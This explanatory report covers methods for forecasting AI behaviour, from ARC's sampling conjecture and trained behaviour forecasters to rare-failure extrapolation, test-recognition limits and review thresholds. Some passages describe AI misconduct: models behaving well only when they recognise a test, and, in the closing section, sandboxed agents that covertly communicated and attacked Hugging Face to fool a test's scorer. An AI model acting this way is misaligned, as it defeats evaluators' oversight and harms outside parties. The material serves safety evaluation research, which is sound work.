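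ARC's plan for larger models is to follow the training run and record structure as it appears. A predictor with limited computing power may be unable to find in the final weights what it could have noticed during training, even though those weights determine the model's behaviour whatever their history. Deliberate scrambling is an extreme case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a model's weights, analysing them could be hopeless, as ARC's Mike Winer accepts in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account of the organisation's work.

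Ordinary training is not designed to scramble anything, so its results may be much easier to read than this worst case, though nobody knows how much easier. The history may therefore still save computation for someone who has the complete current state.

### The conjecture about sampling

ARC believes that the success with random networks is an instance of a general rule. Its matching sampling principle, which it set out in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, holds that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the network to work from. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't have to be able to understand it. Given the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take, the estimate should satisfy

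(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

which is the squared error that sampling would have on average.

Under the rule as it stands, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC prevents this by splitting the input into two parts. An estimator receives a randomly chosen first part and has to estimate the network's average output over all values of the second. Its error only has to be small on average over the random choices. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible first part, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

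ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means never assuming that a system behaves on unchecked inputs as it does on checked ones. Suppose a simple calculation from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but its output is 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs, and the estimate would stay close to 0 until someone found an explanation of why the others should give 1 as well. ARC takes this approach because a highly intelligent system might behave well on every input that looks like a test, though the approach seems perverse for an ordinary program.

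The argument for the conjecture is that a surprising average must have a cause. For example, a rough calculation might predict that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half of the time, when it actually does so only 49% of the time. Sampling could detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the cause is that several parts of the circuit use the same inputs, an explanation can include this and the estimator can allow for it. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, there is no deeper reason to find, but the estimator can check every combination in fewer runs than sampling needs.

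Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

To refute the claim, someone would need to find a kind of network for which sampling gives a good estimate but no mechanistic method does as well, even with the best explanation of the permitted length. That would be hard to prove while "mechanistic" has no definition, because a defender could reply that the right explanation exists and nobody has found it. A practical version, which is easier to refute, says that for any training method, a second program can watch the training and produce the explanation in about the time the training takes. A training method for which no such program works would refute this version. A scrambled program would be a problem only for a method that had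 to work from the weights alone, since the second program could watch the scrambling.

Repeated failure on simple cases would count against the conjecture without disproving it. Winer thinks ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Forecasts from a single run

A predictor can also learn from experience how a model's internal state relates to its later behaviour. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained predictors called Behavior Forecasters. Each forecaster takes one complete run of a reasoning model (the question, the written reasoning and the answer) and makes one of two predictions about how the model will behave.

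Rerun consistency is the chance that the model would give the same answer if asked again. Levy and colleagues measured it by running the model ten times on each question and comparing each answer with the other nine. If the model answers A in seven runs and B in three, each A matches six of the other nine answers and scores 0.67, while each B matches two and scores 0.22.

Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the answer depends on one part of the question, such as a single piece of evidence. To measure it, they ran the model ten more times with that part removed. If the share of runs that give answer A drops from 90% to 30%, the score is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. They used only questions on which at least 70% of the original runs agreed.

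When the true share of an answer is near half, the share measured from ten runs can easily be off by 15 percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster would not match these scores exactly.

The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. The questions came from sets of logic puzzles, mathematical word problems (for OLMo only) and claims to check against Wikipedia. Each forecaster began as a copy of the target model with a small new output layer, and Levy and colleagues then trained all of its weights. For comparison, they gave the same runs to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for the same forecasts. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 means no relation:

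| | Sensitivity, OLMo | Consistency, OLMo | Sensitivity, Qwen | Consistency, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The forecaster did best in every column, but its lead on sensitivity for OLMo was small. Its large lead on consistency for OLMo didn't hold for every kind of question. It scored 0.63 on the logic puzzles and Claude scored 0.07, but Claude was slightly ahead on the Wikipedia claims, 0.61 to 0.58. None of them did well on the word problems, where the forecaster scored 0.14.

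Levy and colleagues estimate that a forecast takes less than 1/10,000 of the computation that GPT-5.4 or Claude needs, though they don't show how they calculated this. A large saving is plausible because the forecaster is much smaller and processes the text once, while the other two write long reasoning of their own.

The figure leaves out the model runs needed to produce the training data. Questions in the sensitivity test averaged 58 removable parts. If the rest of the data was similar, the 5,628 questions took more than three million runs of OLMo. A developer who wants forecasts for a few hundred questions would do better to rerun the model on them. A forecaster is worth training for a service that answers millions of similar questions and must decide immediately which answers a person should check.

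A forecaster can also fail on a kind of question it wasn't trained on. Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two of the three sets and tested them on the third. For consistency on logic puzzles, the correlation was 0.005, which is no better than guessing. It rose to 0.44 after at most about 600 further training steps on logic puzzles, but those steps needed new labelled data.

### What the written reasoning adds

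GPT-5.4 and Claude treated the reasoning as ordinary English, which is probably unreliable. Earlier experiments that Levy and colleagues cite found that a hint in the question can change a model's answer without appearing in the reasoning. Others found that changing a step of the reasoning often doesn't change the answer. A person who reads "the second document proves the claim" may therefore wrongly conclude that the answer depended on that document. A trained forecaster doesn't rely on what the sentences mean, so if OLMo tends to repeat a certain phrase in runs with unstable answers, the forecaster can learn the connection even if the phrase has nothing to do with doubt.

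This may not be the main reason for the gap, however. The forecaster trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same sets of questions, while GPT-5.4 and Claude had none. A version of the forecaster that saw only the question scored 0.35 on consistency, higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude, which saw the whole run. Much of the forecaster's advantage could therefore come from having learned which questions are difficult for OLMo. Seeing the full run raised its score to 0.57, so the reasoning does seem to contain useful information about consistency.

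The model's reasoning contains very little that the forecaster could use to predict sensitivity. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning hurt performance substantially on both tasks, but their results don't support this for sensitivity, where the score fell only from 0.723 to 0.714 when they removed the reasoning and kept everything else the same.

They also conclude that a forecaster needs to start from the target's own weights. A forecaster with the same design but random starting weights scored 0.53 on sensitivity instead of 0.72, and 0.48 on consistency instead of 0.57. This shows that starting from a trained model helps, but not that the model has to be the target, because they didn't test a different trained model of the same size. Access to the target's weights was also not enough by itself, since the sensitivity score was 0.25 when they froze OLMo's weights and trained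 only the new output layer.

### Whether a model can predict itself

If the target's own weights do help, a model might predict itself better than any other model can. Levy and colleagues showed OLMo one of its own runs and asked it for the same forecasts, without extra training. In the better of two formats, it scored 0.23 on sensitivity and 0.16 on consistency, well below GPT-5.4 and Claude. But OLMo is far less capable than those models and may have failed because the task was too difficult, so the result doesn't settle whether a model has special access to its own behaviour.

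To separate the two, researchers can have two models predict themselves and each other after the same training. Suppose the shares of correct predictions are:

| | Predicting model A | Predicting model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 52% | 58% |

Models A and B each predict their own behavior better than the other model predicts it, by an average of 8 percentage points. This can't be just because A is the better forecaster, since A would then also predict B better than B does. Nor can it be just because A is easier to predict, since B would also find A easier to predict.

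Felix Binder and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They also fine-tuned other models to predict the same replies. The first models predicted their own replies better than the other models did, even when the other model was generally more capable. They remained accurate after the researchers changed the models' behaviour, so they were not just repeating what they had learned from the first set of replies. The researchers found this advantage on simple tasks but could not produce it on more complex ones.

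This may be because a model can work out a short reply internally and report a feature of it. Doing so would be a small-scale version of running a copy, and it would help little with a reply that takes thousands of words of reasoning to reach.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models actually gave to the text. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of another model with nearly the same knowledge. This result and that of Binder and colleagues can both be right, because Song and colleagues only asked questions, while Binder and colleagues trained their models to make predictions. An overseer should therefore not assume that an ordinary model's statements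 about what it would do are more accurate than another model's forecast.

### Scoring explanations by their forecasts

A Behavior Forecaster can predict that an answer is unstable, but it gives no reason. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs one, though someone who only has to decide whether to have a person check the answer may not. An explanation can sound convincing and still be false, so it needs to be tested. Levy and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often judge explanations by how accurate the resulting forecasts are.

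Suppose a company's chatbot refuses a refund and explains that the order was more than 30 days old. To test this explanation, the company could:

1. Write a set of altered requests, some with a newer order, some with a politer customer, and some with a different product.
2. Ask one group of people to forecast the chatbot's decision on each, without seeing the explanation.
3. Ask a second group to do the same with the explanation.
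4. Run the chatbot on the altered requests and compare the errors of the two groups.

With the notation from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, where S is the penalty for a forecast p̂ when the outcome is v, the value of an explanation e is

G = E[S(p̂(V | x), v)] − E[S(p̂(V | x, e), v)]

where x is the altered request. If the average squared error is 0.25 without the explanation and 0.10 with it, G is 0.15. If the chatbot had really refused because the customer was rude, the explanation would lead people to expect refunds for rude customers with new orders, and G could be negative.

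Whoever writes the explanation shouldn't know the altered requests in advance, because they could then list the answers instead of explaining them. ARC had to close this loophole in its conjecture. When two causes usually occur together, some of the requests also have to include one without the other. If rude customers mostly have old orders, an explanation based on the order's age will give good forecasts for typical requests even if the real cause is rudeness.

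G depends on who makes the forecasts. An explanation as long as the model's weights would be useless to a person but could help one of ARC's estimators. A company that relies on human reviewers should therefore test explanations on people like those reviewers.

Levy and colleagues came close to testing whether written reasoning explains a model's answer. They gave GPT-5.4 OLMo's reasoning, and it forecast which parts of the question the answer depended on, with a correlation of 0.67. But they report no comparison in which GPT-5.4 got only the question and the answer. It might have done as well without the reasoning, which made almost no difference to the trained forecaster on the same task.

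## Predicting rare failures and behaviour in new situations

Most of the methods so far predict a system's behaviour from observations of similar cases. There is much less evidence of this kind if a failure is too rare to appear in tests, or if people will use the system in conditions that the tests did not include.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 10,000 questions and sees no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, and the test questions are independent random draws from the questions that users will ask, the chance of this result is

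(1 − p)^10,000 ≈ e^(−10,000p)

If a system's failure rate is 0.03%, the chance that it passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure is about 5%, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. A company that sees no failures in 10,000 such tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. This is the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

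A rate of 0.03% would still produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the company would need 300 million tests without a failure.

The real limit is often higher than 3/n. If an automatic grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If the 10,000 questions are 100 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the wording makes little difference, the company has in effect run 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

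### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats a test that almost failed in the same way as one that came nowhere near failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the difference. A model's replies are partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal might get harmful instructions once in a million tries. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probabilities in a large deployment from the highest ones in a small evaluation:

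1. Draw m queries from the same source as the deployment queries, and estimate each query's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to a deployment of n queries. The score that one query in n exceeds is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
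5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The paper prints the formula in step 4 with a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line in step 3.

In terms of probabilities, the method assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
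|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (forecast) |

The exponent halves in each row. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include a query that produces a failure about a tenth of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line far enough into the tail. They chose it by informal analogy with scaling laws, so its main support is how well the forecasts work.

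### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of risk, misuse and misaligned action, using Claude models from 2024. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract information about making or handling them. For misaligned action, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy important information such as the model's own weights to an outside location.

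They forecast three quantities: the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad reply in the whole deployment. That last chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a bad reply. For example, 10,000 queries that each have a 0.01% chance of a bad reply have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

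For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the evaluation scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
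| Misaligned action: share above a threshold | 1.1 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A company that makes only one forecast cannot tell which group that forecast is in.

Most of the misuse forecasts used the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for harm. The model can calculate this in a single pass, but a real reply could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude in deployments of up to 10,000 queries. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability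 stayed below 50% in the evaluation but rose above it in deployment.

### Where the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues name two limits. Their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluations, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They expect the trend to extend further, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested. They also varied the number of queries but not the kind, whereas real attackers adjust their queries to the model and users find new uses for it.

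A forecast can also fail when the source of the queries stays the same. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that a small evaluation may miss a rare kind of query that a large deployment will include. In their example, a language model has to keep a password secret, and about one prompt in 300 is a specially optimised attack. An evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was usually based only on ordinary prompts. If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster that sees only the common prompts can predict the rare scores well.

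They found the same kind of error with real prompts. They took messages labelled "toxic" from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In the misuse experiments, by contrast, the forecast of the highest probability was too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain the difference. The usual estimate of how rare each top score is tends to make the line too steep, which pushes forecasts up. A missing kind of query pushes them down, and a curved tail can push them either way. A company therefore can't assume that its forecast will overestimate the risk.

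The errors were larger when the evaluation and deployment used different kinds of query. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password evaluation only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others.

They fix this by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version that changed the model very little cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about 3.

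Such training can go wrong, because a forecast also becomes more accurate if the model becomes as dangerous as the forecast implies. In one early experiment without safeguards, the forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score. The method needs scores from a deployment-sized set of training prompts, and they tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds. They have not shown that a developer can use it to prepare for a kind of failure missing from the training set.

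### Estimating a rare reply with fewer samples

A forecaster has to measure the top ten scores before using them, and it takes tens of thousands of samples to directly measure a reply that appears once in 10,000 tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They found that many of the requests occasionally produced a harmful reply. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

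Their method, importance sampling, takes samples from a version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference:

Estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are replies from the unsafe version. For each reply, q is the probability that the unsafe version gives it, p is the probability that the original model gives it, and h is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.

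Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half of the time. Each harmful sample from the unsafe version counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. About 250 of 500 such samples are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's true rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

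Real replies vary, so the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it writes harmful replies that the original would almost never write, nearly all the weights are tiny and a few large ones determine the result. Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by weakening the direction in the model's activations linked to refusing requests. To keep it close to the original, they could mix the two models' probabilities, or let the unsafe version begin a reply and the original finish it. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then used them for all the requests.

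The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, about 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. Direct sampling is only a rough check at such low rates. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.18%, and zero failures give an upper limit of 0.03% by the rule of three. Some estimates were below one in a billion, too low for any practical amount of direct sampling to confirm.

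A risk estimate for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the risk from another. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. In direct sampling of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each wording, the original wordings produced a harmful reply for 11% of the requests and the worst rewrites for 61%.

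The rewrites gave them 7,725 queries, which they split at random into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of evaluation queries have a risk above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The predictions agreed well with the results in the deployment set.

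This test was easier than it may appear, because the individual rewrites seem to have been split between the two sets, so nearly all of the 309 requests would have had versions in both. If so, the agreement shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is much easier than predicting the risk from new requests. The formula also gives zero probability to any risk higher than the highest in the evaluation set, because F(τ) is 1 from that point on. To forecast such risks, a company could combine the two methods, using importance sampling to estimate each query's probability and the straight line to extrapolate.

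Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful replies. The experiments covered single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to models that do and to longer conversations, but have not tested either extension.

### Two agents that pass the same tests

More samples cannot show what a system will do in a situation outside the tests. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour alone about what it will do in such a situation. They assume the agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what in the world, and chooses the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume the model is right about the results of every action under the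 test conditions.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support for the first assumption by proving that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent encodes a model of its environment. But the proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to choose its actions.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can see which type a patient is. Types 1 and 4 naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. In the tests, A works for types 3 and 4, and B works for types 1, 2 and 4. Two agents that know these results will both choose B, because it works for 60% of patients and A works for 40%.

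The agents then treat patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to the blood pressure of types 1 and 4. The agents agree about those two types, because the second drug changes nothing for them, but disagree about the other three. In the first agent's model, A now works for none of those three types and B works for two. In the second agent's model, A works for all three and B for none.

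| | A works for | B works for | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, both agents | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first agent's model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second agent's model | 80% | 40% | A |

Only tests on patients who take the second drug would tell these agents apart, because both models are exactly right about all other patients. Moore's three-state machine also had states that some tests could not tell apart but a different test could.

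### When the bounds are narrow enough to use

Although the observer doesn't know the agent's model, the tests still limit what the model can contain. Bellot and colleagues derive the widest range of preferences that fits the tests. In simple cases like this one, where a treatment either works or fails and does not affect the patient's blood pressure, the range has a short form. Let q be the share of test patients who already had the blood pressure that the drug will produce. Let δ be how much more often B worked than A among those patients. In the new situation, the agent's expected success rate with B minus its expected success rate with A must lie between

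qδ − (1 − q) and qδ + (1 − q)

The term qδ comes from patients like those in the tests. For the other patients, a share of 1 − q, the agent might believe that one treatment always works and the other never does.

In the example, q is 0.4. Among types 1 and 4, B always worked and A worked half the time, so δ is 0.5. The range is −0.4 to 0.8, which includes both agents' values, 0.6 and −0.4. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

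The observer can rule out A only if the lower limit is above zero, which requires

q > 1/(1 + δ)

| B's advantage over A in the tests (percentage points) | Share of test patients who must already have had the condition |
|---|---|
| 100 | More than 50% |
| 50 | More than 67% |
| 20 | More than 83% |
| 10 | More than 91% |

The bounds are therefore useful when a condition that was common in testing becomes universal. If the condition never occurred in testing, q is 0 and the range runs from −1 to 1, which covers every possible preference.

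Better analysis of the same tests cannot narrow these bounds, because for each limit there is a world model that fits the tests and reaches it. The observer needs more information. Tests in several environments can help, as can knowing which parts of the situation affect each other. If the observer knows that something about patients' blood pressure will change, but not how, the observer cannot rule out anything. If the observer and the agent also know that 90% of the new patients will have the relevant blood pressure, the lower limit in the example rises from −1 to at least −0.55, which is still too low to rule out A.

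Real agents will rarely meet the assumptions exactly. If the agent's beliefs about the test conditions can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent pursues a goal that only usually agrees with the patient's recovery, it falls to −0.64. The theory doesn't cover agents that don't consistently pursue any goal.

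The company in this example could instead test the agent on some patients who take the second drug, which would be much simpler. The bounds matter most for situations that nobody can safely create in advance.

### Systems that recognise a test

An agent can pick up on signs that it is being tested, such as invented companies or an unusually obvious chance to misbehave. If it behaves differently when those signs are present, its test results do not represent its behaviour in use.

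Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and never fails in those. In the other tests and in all real use, it fails at the same rate, f. The tests then show a failure rate of only (1 − r)f, and after n tests without a failure, the 95% limit on the rate in real use is

3 / (n(1 − r))

| Share of 10,000 tests that the model recognises | Limit on the failure rate in use | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
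|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 90% | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 3% | 3 million |
| All | No limit | Any number |

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use, so a high recognition rate doesn't by itself make test results misleading. Evaluators therefore have to measure both how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. One way to measure the change is to give the model the same task with and without the signs of a test, which works only if the evaluators know what those signs are.

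The more advanced methods do not avoid this problem. Fitting a straight line through the top ten scores extrapolates from the model's behaviour on the test queries. Importance sampling estimates how often the original model would fail in the test, which may differ from how often it would fail in use. Forecasters that read a model's reasoning, like those of Levy and colleagues, also learn from test runs. In the theory of Bellot and colleagues, an agent that recognises every test never experiences the condition "this is real use" during testing, so q is 0 and the tests rule out nothing.

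People can also hide a behaviour in a model so that limited testing will not reveal it.

Evidence from real use is less likely to be distorted by the system detecting that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluations from past queries or small trial releases, and continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after the full release. If the highest probabilities begin to rise, the developer may have time to respond before the first serious failure. This monitoring gives less protection against a failure that comes without near misses, such as one that depends on a condition that has not yet occurred.

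## Acting on an imperfect prediction

An overseer can make good decisions with a roughly right forecast if they know how wrong it could be and notice when it no longer applies. Both are much easier if they write the forecast down before seeing any results.

### Recording and scoring a forecast

Before a company starts a trial of its invoice-paying agent, for example, it should record:

1. What it is forecasting, such as the share of invoices that the agent will pay wrongly.
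2. Which system the forecast covers, including the model version, instructions, tools and stored memory.
3. The forecast and its error range, such as 1%, with a 95% range of 0.5% to 2%.
4. What it will do after each possible result. It might give the agent more suppliers if the error rate is below 1%, and stop the trial if the rate is above 2%.
5. When the forecast expires.

A company that chooses the range afterwards can easily persuade itself that it expected whatever happened.

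Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the forecasts separate likely failures from unlikely ones. It is the average of (p − v)², where p is the forecast probability of an event, and v is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0.

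For example, suppose the agent pays ten invoices and gets two wrong:

| Forecast chance of error | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20% for every invoice | 0.16 |
| 50% for four invoices, including the two errors, and 0% for the rest | 0.10 |
| 0% for every invoice | 0.20 |

The first two forecasters are both calibrated, but the second's forecasts are more useful, because they let a person find both errors by checking only four invoices. In practice, ten invoices would be far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

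The Brier score is a poor guide to rare failures. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 10,000, the second term adds less than 0.1% to the score, even though the forecaster has understated the risk tenfold. Counting failures shows the error more clearly. Over 10,000 payments, this forecaster expects one failure, but the company will see about ten.

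### When to call a reviewer

A review is worth paying for if it prevents more harm on average than it costs. If a review costs C and prevents a harm of H that has probability p, the company should review when

p > C/H

With a cost of $10 and a harm of $10,000, it should review any payment with a risk above 1 in 1,000.

This assumes that the reviewer always catches the problem. If the reviewer catches only half of problems, a review prevents half as much harm on average and is worth paying for only when the chance of a problem is above 1 in 500. The company may then do better to spend the money on training its reviewers. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites warnings that having a person in the loop can create a false sense of security.

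If the forecaster states only a tenth of the true risk, the same rule gives wrong decisions:

| True risk | Stated risk | Decision | Average harm without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | Review | $200 |
| 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 | No review | $50 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 | No review | $20 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | No review | $5 |

The second and third decisions are wrong, as is every decision about a payment with a true risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If 10,000 payments each have a true risk of 1 in 200, skipping the reviews saves $100,000 but leads to about 50 failures, which cost $500,000.

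A company that knows about the error can lower its threshold to a stated risk of 1 in 10,000. If the forecaster was actually right, this wastes at most $9 per payment, by spending $10 to prevent $1 of expected harm. Keeping the old threshold when the forecaster understates the risk costs up to $90 per payment. So if the company isn't sure which is true, it should usually review more payments.

The error range can change the decision too. Suppose the best estimate is 1 in 3,000, but the true risk is equally likely to be that figure, ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of the three is about 1 in 800, so the company should review, even though its best estimate is below the threshold. Errors this large are realistic, since many of Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

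Reviewers see only the payments that the forecaster rates as risky. If it understates the risk of the other payments, the company won't find out unless it learns of their failures some other way. The company should therefore also review a random sample of those payments. At a true risk of 1 in 200, it would have to check about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

### When a forecast expires

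A measured failure rate may stay accurate for months if a model has fixed weights, keeps no memory and gets the same kinds of questions, but forecasts about agents usually become outdated sooner.

After 50 correct invoices from one supplier, an agent that stores memories might save a note that this supplier's invoices need no checking, and then pay a false one. A fresh copy of the agent would not have that note, so the company using the agent could instead test a copy that includes its current memory.

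An agent's tools change even when the agent stays the same. A button on a website may move, or a software update may open a security gap. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in warns that several harmless-looking changes can combine to create such a gap, and recommends continually using AI agents to test whether security guarantees still hold.

Contact between agents can make a forecast wrong even if it was accurate for each agent alone. Suppose 1,000 isolated agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way around a restriction. On average, 0.1 of them will discover it. If the first to find it tells the others, there is about a 10% chance that all 1,000 will know, so each agent's chance of knowing is almost a thousand times higher than it was in isolation.

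These changes should trigger a new forecast:

| Change | Why the old forecast may be wrong |
|---|---|
| A new model version or further training | The weights are different |
| New instructions or fewer safeguards | The tests measured the whole system, not just the model |
| A new tool or permission | The agent can take actions that the tests did not include |
| Longer runs or harder tasks | The agent has more time and reason to try unusual methods |
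| Contact with other agents | Discoveries can spread, so failures are no longer independent |
| More stored memory than in the tests | The agent's current state is different |
| A near miss, or a result outside the forecast range | The forecast may have been wrong from the start |

AI companies' early rules focused on changes to the model. According to a forum summary, the first *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* included a commitment to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned tests during training and before and after deployment. A trigger based on compute would miss a new tool or an opportunity for agents to communicate, both of which mattered in July 2026.

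### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI ran a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer that limits what an agent can reach. It expected the agents to work separately, without open internet access. A shared service was supposed to let them install software and nothing else. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

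According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through the shared service and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to get information that would help them fool the program that scored the test. They believed this program would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

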